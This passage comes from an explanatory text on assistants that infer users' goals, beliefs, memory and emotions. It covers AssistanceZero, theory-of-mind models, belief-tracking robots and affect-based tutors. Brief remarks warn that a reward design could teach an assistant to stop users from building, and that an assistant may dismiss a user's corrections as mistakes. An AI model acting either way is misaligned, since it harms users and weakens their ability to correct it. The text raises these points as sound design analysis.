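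Laidlaw and colleagues first used a fixed user model that imitated recorded players, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant. They then tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. A version with memory built 0.0% of the house on average. Because the reward also depends on the user's actions, it is a noisy measure of what the assistant did right. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing blocks usually loses points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. The best variant built 7.2%, partly because it received points only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that such a reward could teach an assistant to stop the user from building.

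Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. A chess program knows the rules and can see the position. This assistant knows neither the goal nor what the user will do next, so its network has two extra outputs. From the history so far, it produces:

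- probabilities for the assistant's next action;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- a prediction of the goal, as probabilities for each kind of block at each location;
- probabilities for the user's next action.

The search uses all four. In each simulated future, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks an assistant action, favouring those that the network rates highly, that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
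2. It draws a user action from the predicted probabilities and works out how both actions change the building.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined yet. There it uses the network's estimate of future reward, and updates the averages for all the actions that led to it.

After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often. During training, the network learns to match the results of the search, the rewards that followed, the user's real actions and the true house.

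Suppose the network assigns a probability p that an empty location should hold a brick. Placing one there earns an expected p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, so it is worthwhile when p is above one half, leaving aside later effects. The calculation needs only the probability for that location, so about 11,000 numbers can stand in for a belief over 10^400 houses. These numbers can't represent that two walls will be either both brick or both stone, but the network can revise its predictions for one wall based on what the user does with the other.

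The table compares the results on houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | User's block actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it chose actions straight from the network, without searching, so its gain over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play. In a separate test, a version without memory contributed nothing, compared with 25% for the full version. The network also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. When the researchers removed a penalty that kept new predictions close to earlier ones, the assistant's share fell to 18%.

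### Comparing eight user models

An assistant that suits a simulated user may not suit a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight user models with recordings of five people, who built 18 houses in total, half of them with an experienced player's help. Two models were trained only to earn rewards, and one of these approximates a Boltzmann-rational user. Three imitated the recordings. The other three used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but starts from the imitation model's probabilities. The prediction error in the table is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actions people took.

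| User model | Error, people building alone | Error, people with a helper | House built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards only, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| rewards only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| imitation of solo play | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| imitation of assisted play | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| imitation of both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo play | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
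| piKL, assisted play | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| real people | – | – | 80% |

The reward-only models build too fast and predict people badly. If the errors are in natural logarithms, as is usual, spreading the probability evenly over 20,000 actions would score about 9.9. The PPO model scored worse than that, so it must have given high probability to actions that people didn't take. Imitation predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, because small errors add up and lead the model into situations that aren't in the recorded data. The piKL models predict almost as well as imitation and build at close to human speed.

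The researchers then trained an assistant with each user model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with piKL users did best overall, and those trained with reward-only users did worst. This is good evidence against relying on rewards alone in a task where people can place correct blocks in thousands of different orders. It is weaker evidence for tasks with one obvious approach, where a reward-based model has fewer ways to mispredict the user.

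Memory also made the user model more accurate. Without it, the best imitation model's error rose from 1.89 to 2.13. People may act on what they remember, or the memory may help the model recognise what kind of player it is imitating. Either way, the current state and the goal don't fully predict what people do, although the formal definition of the game assumes they do.

### The test with real players

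Laidlaw and colleagues then asked 16 people to build a house five times each. After a practice round, the participants built it once alone and once with each of three helpers, in varying order and without being told who or what was helping. One helper was a human expert, and another was an assistant trained with AssistanceZero and the best piKL user model. The third was an imitator, first trained to predict users' actions without seeing the goal and then fine-tuned to copy the expert.

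On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its response to corrections impressed several participants. When it had built a wall too high and the player removed one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra row.

The study supports inferring the user's goal and planning based on it, but its comparison with imitation is weaker because the imitator had only nine recorded sessions of the expert to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as it needed. The study also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on people's ratings, as most chatbots are, because the researchers found it hard to say how people should judge a single action, such as a step to the left.

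More importantly, the user's goal was the only thing hidden from the assistant. The players had a complete plan of the house, and it never changed. Both sides could see every block, so there was no archive for the player to overlook. The game didn't include the player's mood or false beliefs, and the assistant couldn't ask questions. A misplaced block lost 1 point, as much as a correct one earned, whereas an unwanted document hurts the office user twice as much as the right one helps. Training also required the true goal of every simulated game, but a software company rarely knows for certain what its users wanted.

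### Inferring goals from language

Users of an office program can also type what they want. The assistant treats a sentence as another action, with a probability under each goal. Suppose that after opening "Reports", the user types "I need last year's numbers". Half of the users who want the old report would write this, and so would a fifth of those who want a new one, since they may need the numbers to fill it in. The odds in favour of the old report rise from 4 to 4 × 0.5/0.2 = 10, and the assistant's belief that the user wants it rises from 0.80 to 0.91.

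Nobody can list every goal and every sentence in advance, but language models can help. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), Carol has to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise party without knowing what Alice likes to eat. A language model writes 20 hypotheses about Alice's taste, and inverse planning then adjusts their probabilities as Alice makes choices.

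*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a kitchen robot. A person asks for something like "a quick Italian dinner" and starts to cook. After each step, a language model revises a list of likely dishes and scores how well each fits the request and the actions so far. If the robot is still uncertain enough about the dish to justify interrupting, it asks a question.

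The test used 967 simulated cooking sessions. The percentages show how often the robot's first guess was right and how often the true dish was among its top three guesses, averaged over the steps of each session.

| Method | First guess right | In the top three | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| dialogue only | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| both, without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
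| both, with questions | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Combining words and actions hardly improved the first guess, but it narrowed the list and prevented most of the unnecessary steps. Asking about two questions per session improved the first guess, though the last row also uses a larger language model. With the smaller model, the first guess was right 75.2% of the time. The conditions were favourable because the simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. The trial with real people had only three participants, all from the researchers' own group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computing time at each step.

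A language model can also write the user model. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) give a language model a description of a situation, such as a maze in which coloured keys open doors to gems. The language model writes a small program containing the rules of the maze and the player's possible goals and beliefs. A separate program then calculates the probability of each goal from the player's moves, on the assumption that the player is Boltzmann-rational.

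In two classic psychology tasks, the method's results correlated with people's judgments at 0.75 to 0.87, compared with 0.33 to 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 model answering directly. When a small language model had to draw conclusions from the same written programs without the separate calculation, the correlation fell to between −0.08 and 0.20, so the calculation mattered, at least with that model. In the maze tasks, o3 was often as good as the full method. All these comparisons use human observers' judgments as the benchmark, which can differ from what the player really wanted.

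In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) predict what people will do without modelling their goals. They point out that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could explain what a person has done so far. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action probability 1 − ε and splits the remaining ε equally among the other actions. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of programs that predict well. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1, a program that predicts the next action correctly gains weight by a factor of 0.9/0.025 = 36 relative to one that predicts it wrongly.

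ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the methods it was compared with, including behaviour cloning and inverse planning, and it predicted human players about as well as other people did. It favours short programs, which is a sound rule for prediction. This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann, who show only that simplicity fails to identify goals. But an assistant also needs to infer the user's goals. A script such as "open the archive, then the newest file" predicts the next click, but if the archive is offline, the script doesn't indicate whether a copy from a colleague would do just as well.

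Users may also ask for something different from what they want. *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (Gallaba, Arabat et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a website that displays the latest technology news every day. If the aim is to keep up with the news, a daily email might be enough. The paper's tool, AlignMind, asks about the user's beliefs and intentions before it writes a list of requirements. The paper cites earlier research in which language models wrote code instead of asking questions in more than 60% of the tasks that needed clarification.

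In 150 scenarios, a panel of language models rated AlignMind's requirements above those from a single prompted model, and their vocabulary was eight times as rich. Neither measure shows that AlignMind understood the users correctly, since a detailed list of requirements can describe the wrong product. It also used about 30 times as much text to produce its requirements.

### Signs of a wrong user model

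An assistant with a wrong user model often appears confident. Suppose the office user wants the report from two years ago, which isn't one of the two goals the assistant considers. The user opens the folder for that year. The user model gives this click a probability of 0.01 if the user wants last year's report and 0.001 if they want a new one. If the assistant's belief that the user wants last year's report was 0.80, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.976, and the assistant opens the wrong report. The click was very unlikely under both goals, but rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 hides this.

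The warning sign is the low total before rescaling, 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0082. If totals this low keep occurring, none of the goals the assistant is considering explains the user's behavior. A designer can also add a goal called "something else". If this goal starts with a probability of 0.05 and makes ten possible clicks equally likely, the same click raises its probability to 0.39. The probability that the user wants last year's report falls to 0.59, which gives the assistant a reason to ask.

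Another sign is that corrections have too little effect. Suppose four clicks have raised the belief that the user wants last year's report to 0.987. The assistant opens the report, and the user closes it immediately. Nine in ten users who want a new report would do this. If only one in fifty users who want the old report would do the same, the belief falls to 0.63. But if the user model assumes that half of them would, perhaps because they only wanted to check a figure, the belief falls only to 0.977. That is still above the threshold, so the assistant opens the same report again.

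An assistant that infers β as well as the goal can dismiss a correction as a careless mistake instead of treating it as evidence about the goal. If it does, the more often the user objects, the less weight it gives their objections. A designer can limit this by giving deliberate corrections, such as "undo", a high reliability that the assistant can't revise.

Language models show both problems when they do the whole inference themselves. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by giving them descriptions of planning problems, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions, then asking them to assign a probability to each goal. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest probability, even if it tied with others. The paper compared the models with an older method that counts how many of the necessary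 steps towards each goal the agent has completed.

| Method | 10% of actions shown | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| counting necessary steps | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% |

GPT-4o relied on what is usually true in such problems and did no better after seeing every action than after seeing a tenth of them. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time of the tests, did use the evidence, but it narrowed its answer too early. When it had seen 30% of the actions instead of 10%, the average number of goals it ranked first, counting ties, fell from 4.6 to 2.0, and it was right less often. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, did best partly because it kept more goals under consideration at the start. Qwen 3.5-9B got only a quarter right even after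 seeing all the actions. The prompt asked for the probabilities before any explanation, which may have made some of the models less accurate.

A designer can run the same kind of test on the office assistant. The designer gives testers a goal and checks whether the assistant's belief in that goal rises as they work. When the belief is about 0.9, it should be right about nine times out of ten. The testers should also deliberately correct the assistant to see whether it changes course. If the assistant fails even though the true goal is on its list, the user model may be wrong about what users know. For example, some users may click on the template only because they think a colleague has deleted the archive.

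## How to infer what the user knows and believes

People act on what they believe, whether or not it is true, so an assistant that is wrong about a user's beliefs can also be wrong about their goal.

Suppose the company has moved the template from "Reports" to a new folder, "Templates", but left the archive in "Reports". Three quarters of users know about the move, whichever report they want. At each step, a user who wants the old report does something in "Reports" with probability 0.8, whether or not they know about the move. A user who wants a new report does so with probability 0.1 if they know and 0.9 if they don't.

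A user who wants a new report acts in "Reports" with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. This matches the original user model, which was right on average but combined two groups that behave very differently. To distinguish these groups, the assistant needs a joint belief about the user's goal and knowledge. The table assumes that the user hasn't yet noticed that the template is gone.

| Goal | Knows about the move | At the start | After one action in "Reports" | After two |
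|---|---|---|---|---|
| old report | yes | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.615 |
| old report | no | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| new report | yes | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| new report | no | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.173 |

After one action, the probability that the user wants the old report is 0.80, as in the original example. But the probability that the user doesn't know about the move also rises, from 0.25 to 0.35. The second action hardly changes the belief about the goal, whereas in two simpler models it is strong evidence.

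| Model | Belief in the old report after one action | After two |
|---|---|---|
| goal and knowledge together | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| goal only | 0.80 | 0.914 |
| goal only, assuming everyone knows about the move | 0.923 | 0.990 |

The goal-only model gives the second action too much weight because it ignores that both actions depend on whether the user knows about the move. Among users who want a new report and have already acted in "Reports" once, 75% don't know about the move. Such users act there again with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The second action therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the old report by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The goal-only model multiplies them by 8/3 again, as if the user's knowledge were drawn independently for each action.

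The third model does the most harm because its belief of 0.990 is above the 0.967 threshold for acting without asking. The assistant therefore opens last year's report, expecting a value of 9.7. Under the correct belief of 0.82, opening the report is worth 4.6 on average, and asking is worth 9. The goal-only assistant would still ask at this point, but after four such user actions it would open the report too. The joint belief would then be 0.79, slightly lower than after two actions, because uninformed users looking for the template act in "Reports" even more often than users looking for the old report.

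### Bayesian theory of mind

Cognitive scientists use the same kind of joint inference to explain how people understand each other, and call it Bayesian theory of mind. In the model of Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, an observer assumes that the person they are watching solves a POMDP. The person chooses actions that are likely to achieve their goal without too much effort. The observer then works backwards from the actions. For a single action a, the calculation is

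P(b₀, b₁, g, z, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, g) · P(b₁ | z, b₀) · P(z | s) · P(b₀, g, s)

Here s is the true situation, g is the person's goal, z is what the person perceives, and b₀ and b₁ are the person's beliefs before and after perceiving z. The last factor is what the observer thinks before seeing the action. The other three describe how the person perceives the situation, updates their belief and acts on the updated belief. The person's actions follow the Boltzmann model.

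In the main example, a hungry student leaves an office to find a food truck. The Korean truck is in view, but a building hides a second parking space, which may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck would be there, although that truck never appears.

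An observer who assumes that the student knows where every truck is can't reach this conclusion. A student who preferred Korean food and knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building would have had no reason to go and look, so the observer would have to treat the detour as a mistake.

Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to rate a student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 animated scenes of this kind. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with the average ratings.

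| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| walking takes no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| cues from the student's movements, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Assuming the student knows everything makes the inferences about both beliefs and desires less accurate. The movement cues predicted the belief ratings almost as well as the full model did, but they needed ten weights fitted to people's answers and did worst on desires.

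Adding beliefs to the unknowns also makes the inference harder, because many pairs of belief and goal can explain the same action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), an earlier version of this work, gives the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed the book badly enough to try. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and only wanted the returns box.

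Beliefs are usually harder to infer than goals. As the 2011 paper points out, a hand moving towards a glass shows that someone wants a drink, but no movement shows what they think is in the glass. An observer can partly make up for this by considering what the person has seen. In the 2011 study, the full model's correlation with people's belief ratings was 0.76, but it was only 0.39 for a model in which the student's beliefs never changed in response to what the student saw.

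The observer can also learn about the world from someone who sees more of it. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues hid three food carts from the participants, who had to infer each cart's location from the path of a person searching for lunch. The model's answers correlated with the participants' answers at 0.91. An office assistant that can't see inside the archive could reason the same way. If several users open the archive and leave immediately, last year's report may be missing.

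These studies measure agreement with human observers. The animated students had no real beliefs, so the studies can't show whether the observers or the model would be right about a real person. The hidden carts also allowed only 24 possible worlds. With more possibilities, an assistant might have to estimate the user's goal from its current guess about their beliefs, then use that goal to update its guess about the beliefs, and repeat. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar.

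### Working out what the user has seen

An assistant can often observe what was in front of the user. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) tests how well a robot can use this information to estimate what a person knows. In the study's online game, a person and a robot cook soup together in a kitchen, and each sees only part of it. The robot keeps a record of where everything is. To estimate what the person knows, it keeps a second record and updates it only with objects that have been within the person's view.

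The game paused every 30 seconds to ask the player two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. The robot had to predict the player's answers using either handwritten rules or the language model GPT-4. Among the 30 players in the analysis, both methods predicted about 50–75% of the answers. The players answered about 60–80% of the questions correctly, according to Kolb and Feigh's poster on the study.

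Most changes soon came into the players' view, so a player who took in everything in view would rarely have had a false belief that affected an answer. Yet players often answered wrongly, so the robot's record of what they could see missed much of what they had overlooked, misunderstood or forgotten. This may also be why narrowing the robot's own view made no significant difference to its predictions, although Kolb and Feigh credit the rules it used to resolve conflicting information.

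The office assistant has the same problem if every user received an email about the template's move. All of them could have read it, but only 75% know about the move. If the assistant relied on the record of delivered emails, it would assume that everyone knows and open the wrong document after two clicks.

What the user has seen matters more when a lot has changed out of their sight. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a simulated person leaves a tidy house and comes back to find most objects in new places. A robot follows the person through the rooms for about a minute, using its camera to locate objects and estimate which way the person is facing. If it loses sight of the person, it works out a likely path between where it last saw them and where it saw them next. It then assumes the person noticed every object in their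 field of view that wasn't behind a wall.

The robot's estimate of where the person believed an object to be was wrong by about 0.36 metres on average. Giving the robot perfect information about the objects and the person's movements didn't reduce this error. Much of it came from the simulator, which produced errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nobody had moved anything.

It is more useful to compare the robot's errors about the person's beliefs with the person's own errors about the house, because a robot that assumed the person knew where everything was would make errors of exactly that size. The robot's errors were substantially smaller, so keeping a separate record of the person's beliefs was worthwhile here. But the simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs by the same method as the robot, so the test leaves out the lapses that made real players hard to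 predict in the kitchen. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, but didn't measure how accurately it inferred a real person's beliefs.

### Keeping the assistant's knowledge separate from the user's

Like an assistant that assumes everyone is informed, a language model that has read a whole story may answer questions about a character using facts the character never learned. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, call this "perspective leakage" and try to prevent it by making the model reconstruct the story from the character's point of view.

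Their method, also called UserHarness, goes through the story one event at a time:

1. It records the true state of the world.
2. It works out what each character could observe.
3. It updates each character's beliefs using only those observations.
4. It derives the character's action from their goal and beliefs, then updates the world.

If someone moves an object while a character is out of the room, that character's belief about the object stays the same. A message changes the beliefs only of people who receive it. If two people watch an event together, each can also believe that the other saw it, which lets UserHarness handle beliefs about beliefs. To answer a multiple-choice question, UserHarness rejects options that don't fit this record of beliefs.

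Qian and colleagues tested it on five sets of questions about characters' beliefs, goals and actions. They compared it with other methods, including AutoToM, which uses inverse planning.

| Method | Language model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| direct question | GPT-5.4 | 72.61% |
| rules only | none | 75.63% |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | 82.43% |
| UserHarness | GPT-5.4 | 95.64% |
| UserHarness | Claude Opus | 95.94% |

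The two results for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence for the method, because they use the same language model. The lead over AutoToM is harder to interpret, since AutoToM ran on an older model. Most remaining errors involved several layers of beliefs about beliefs, future actions or social goals.

Accuracy fell when the language models could overrule the answers UserHarness derived. They often rejected correct answers and missed wrong ones. A model that is good at turning a story into a list of events may therefore still be poor at judging the conclusions drawn from that list.

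The rules-only version, which used no language model, answered every question correctly in one of the five sets but only 6.75% in another. Qian and colleagues had refined its rules on the test questions, though without using the answers. They warn that simple rules may be enough to pass some of these tests, in which case the tests would overstate how well language models understand other minds.

The stories also include facts that an assistant usually has to infer, such as who was in the room and who received a message. In the office example, UserHarness could avoid assuming the user knew the template's new location until the user had learned of it. But somebody would still have to decide whether an unopened email, a glance at a notification or an announcement at a meeting counts as learning of it. The rules also assume that a belief lasts until new evidence changes it, so they don't account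 for people forgetting.

### Estimating what the user remembers

A forgetful user can look irrational to an assistant that remembers everything. Someone who opens the same folder three times may be careless, or may have forgotten what was in it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users who choose sensibly given what they remember, but whose memories fade.

Their simulated user starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which end of the T is the right one. At every step, each of the user's memories of seeing the object disappears with probability θ. If θ is 0.4, one sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. Users also adapt to their own forgetfulness:

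- With θ = 0, the user looks once and goes straight to the right end.
- With θ = 0.4, the user looks at the object several times before leaving.
- With θ = 0.7, the user sets off, forgets and goes back to check.
- With θ = 1, the user doesn't look at all and guesses.

The model recalculates the user's belief at each step from the memories the user still has, because losing a memory also changes the conclusions the user drew from it. An ordinary POMDP agent, by contrast, can discard an observation once it has updated its belief.

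The assistant doesn't know θ or what the user currently remembers, so it infers both. For each possible value of θ, it simulates a sample of versions of the user's memory, because calculating every possible sequence of memories would soon take too long. At every step, it adds the latest observation to each version and removes some memories at random. It then calculates what a user with those memories would believe and how likely that user would be to take the action the assistant just saw. The assistant gives more weight to the versions that made the action likely and to the values of θ that produced them.

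In simulations with eleven values of θ, the average error in the estimate was 0.0087 after 100 steps. It had fallen by 90% after 45 steps, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run where the true value was 0.4, the assistant took a while to rule out 0.6, because users with those two values behave similarly.

These results show that the method can recover θ when its model of the user is correct. The simulated users forgot exactly as the model assumed, and the true θ was always one of the eleven values the assistant considered. The assistant also knew how the maze worked and how often users slipped. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their model of forgetting is probably too simple for real people, and they didn't test it with human participants.

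Estimating memory is easier for a teaching program, because it can ask the learner directly. Gori and colleagues describe an artificial teacher, developed by Nioche and others, that teaches foreign-language vocabulary. It shows a word, checks whether the learner knows the translation and gives the right answer if they don't. The program estimates the learner's probability of recalling each word, then uses these estimates to choose the sequence of words that should leave the learner knowing as many as possible on the day of an exam. If it introduces too many new words, the learner forgets most of them, but if it introduces too few, the learner misses words they could have learned.

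The program assumes that memory fades exponentially. To see how one answer helps, suppose that half of all learners recall a word after t days with probability exp(−0.1t) and the other half with probability exp(−0.5t). After two days, the slow forgetters recall it with probability 0.82 and the fast forgetters with probability 0.37. A correct answer raises the probability that the learner is a slow forgetter from 0.50 to 0.69, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.22. If the learner has just seen the right translation and the exam is five days away, the predicted probability of recall is 0.44 after a correct answer and 0.20 after a wrong one. (This simple version leaves out the fact that repetition strengthens memory.)

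Gori and colleagues contrast this teacher with two simpler ones. The first picks words at random, which can work reasonably well for someone with a good memory because it covers many words. The second, the Leitner system, schedules each word by fixed rules based on the learner's last answer. Neither estimates how likely the learner is to recall a word. The comparison illustrates how one framework can describe all three teachers, but it doesn't measure which teaches best.

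A language teacher doesn't have to infer the learner's goal, because the learner has come to learn the words. A wrong answer is therefore fairly clear evidence that the learner doesn't know the word. The drone coach of Wang and colleagues can also take the goal as given, because everyone is trying to fly the course well. It estimates skill instead of memory, using a learner model in which beginners steer almost at random and skilled pilots stay close to what an expert would do. The coach can therefore treat a poor manoeuvre as a sign of low skill. A click in "Reports" is harder for the office assistant to interpret, because the user may be looking for the old report or may not know that the template has moved.

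### Telling the user what they are missing

If an assistant can infer what the user may have missed, it can tell them. After two actions in "Reports", the office assistant still isn't sure which report the user wants. But if the user wants a new one, the probability that they don't know the template has moved is 0.173/(0.173 + 0.006), or about 0.96. A short message saying that the template is now in "Templates" informs them and lets them choose which document to open. The goal-only assistant has no reason to send this message, because it can't represent a user who doesn't know about the move.

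The message also makes the next click more informative. Once the user has read it, the probability of acting in "Reports" is again 0.8 for the old report and 0.1 for a new one. If the user still acts there, the belief in the old report rises from 0.82 to 0.97, just above the threshold for opening it. If the user goes elsewhere, the belief falls to 0.50.

Kolb and colleagues used their household robot in a similar way. When the person wanted to start an activity, such as cooking or doing laundry, the robot listed the objects whose location the person seemed to have wrong. A language model then picked the ones relevant to the activity, so the robot didn't describe all of them.

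The results depended heavily on how the researchers prompted the language model. When it considered the whole list of objects at once, it found 86% of the relevant ones, but only 56% of its choices were relevant. When it reasoned about each object separately, 77% of its choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer the second method because they expect people to mind an unnecessary message more than a missing one. That may be right for laundry but not for a hazard on a factory floor, another use they suggest. The scores measure only whether the model chose objects that the researchers had listed as relevant to the activity, not whether a real person was unaware of where those objects were.

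A reminder helps only if the user remembers it long enough to use it. Zhu and colleagues' assistant could do nothing, remind the user of something they had seen, or suggest the next move, which carried a larger penalty. It learned to leave users with good memories alone and to give moderately forgetful users more hints of both kinds, often just before they had to choose an end of the maze. For the most forgetful users (θ of 0.9 or more), it relied more on suggesting moves, because they were likely to forget a reminder immediately. The simulated users always believed reminders but followed suggested moves only when they were unsure what to do. Real users may ignore either, especially if they are stressed or don't trust the assistant.

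## How to infer the user's emotions, trust and mental load

A tense user may dismiss a reminder they would have read on a calmer day. The assistant can't see feelings directly, just as it can't see goals or beliefs. People also have many feelings at once, and an assistant can't track them all, so it needs a test for which ones to include.

A hidden fact about the user belongs in the model only if it changes what the user will do (their policy), what they will notice (their observations) or how much an outcome is worth to them (the reward). If a mood affects none of these, each action's value doesn't depend on the mood, and the assistant can ignore it. Some effects are indirect. For example, tiredness may matter only because tired people forget sooner, which later changes what they click.

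In the office example, frustration can change what a question costs. Suppose a question costs a calm user 1, as before, but a frustrated user 9. The assistant believes with probability 0.80 that the user wants last year's report, and with probability q that the user is frustrated. Asking is then worth

10 − 1 · (1 − q) − 9q = 9 − 8q

Opening the report is still worth 4, so asking is better only while q is below 0.625.

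| Probability of frustration | Ask first | Open last year's report | Gain from knowing the mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 0.625 | 4 | 4 | 1.88 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The last column is the average gain if the assistant already knew the user's mood before acting. It would then ask calm users and open the report for frustrated ones. The gain is never more than 1.88, so no mood detector, however accurate, can add more than that here.

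The designer also has to include every important effect of frustration. Suppose a frustrated user minds a wrong document twice as much, so it is worth −40 instead of −20. Opening the report is then worth 4 − 4q, and asking is better for every q. If the model included only frustrated users' dislike of questions, the assistant would stop asking the users who mind mistakes most.

### Feelings and social roles

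Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali (2013), in *Affect Control Processes*, made feelings part of the hidden state of a POMDP. Their model, BayesAct, is based on affect control theory, a sociological theory in which every social role and action has three ratings between −4.3 and 4.3, for how good, powerful and active people consider it to be. The ratings come from surveys and differ between cultures. Asghar and Hoey (2015), in *Monte-Carlo Planning for Socially Aligned Agents using Bayesian Affect Control Theory*, report that the role of student has a power rating of 0.7 among English speakers but −0.21 in Japan.

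An event can make someone seem different from their role. Lin, Czarnuch and colleagues, in *Affectively Aligned Cognitive Assistance Using Bayesian Affect Control Theory*, give the example of a nurse who ignores a patient and so seems less kind and less powerful than nurses usually do. The theory calls this mismatch deflection. In its simplest form, it is

D = Σ (fᵢ − τᵢ)²

where the f are the usual ratings of the people and the action, and the τ are the impressions after the event. Ignoring the patient has a deflection of more than 15, and comforting the patient has a deflection of 1.5. According to the theory, people dislike deflection and act to keep it low. Their emotions come from the gap between how they see themselves and how they come across at the moment.

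The assistant doesn't know which role a user identifies with, so BayesAct keeps a few hundred guesses, each covering both agents' roles, the current impressions and the state of the task. One update works like this:

1. The assistant chooses what to do and in what tone.
2. For each guess, it predicts how the user will behave. Behaviour with low deflection is more likely, and the user's role probably stays about the same.
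3. It works out the new impressions and how the task has changed.
4. It observes the user's behaviour, such as a hostile remark, and gives more weight to guesses that made this behaviour likely.
5. It draws a new set of guesses in proportion to these weights and changes the guessed role slightly at random. Without this last change, all the guesses can end up at the same wrong role.

With the default settings, and other things being equal, the weight of a guess is proportional to exp(−D), where D is the deflection. If a remark has a deflection of 2 for a user who identifies as a student and 4 for one who identifies as a boss, "student" gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of "boss".

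In simulations with two BayesAct agents, each usually had a good estimate of the other's role within about 15 steps. But in one run where a simulated user switched between two roles, the estimate lagged by about 30 steps. With such settings, a short-lived mood could end before the assistant detected it.

Hoey and colleagues tested BayesAct in a tutor for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. After each answer, students could click a remark, such as a complaint that the question was too hard, and the tutor replied in a suitable tone. Ten people used this tutor, and another ten used one that picked its replies at random. The first group was more satisfied and found the dialogue more natural, but did not enjoy the sessions significantly more. Random replies are a weak comparison, since they included "I wonder if you are just too stupid for this". The tutor also had little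 to infer, because 37 people had already rated what the remarks expressed.

The other application was COACH, a system that guides people with Alzheimer's disease through washing their hands. Its recorded prompts help some people more than others, and Lin and colleagues suspect that tone is a major reason. In simulations, one fixed tone worked as well as BayesAct for users who identified as a patient, but significantly worse for those who identified as an elder or a boss. But the researchers had programmed the simulated users to get confused by prompts with high deflection, so the simulations couldn't test whether the wrong tone confuses real people.

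Lin and colleagues later built a prototype with a depth camera above the sink. The prototype treated widely spaced hands as a sign of feeling powerful and fast movements as a sign of being active. It didn't measure whether the user's behaviour was friendly. A virtual carer gave the prompts in tones such as "bossy" or "motherly".

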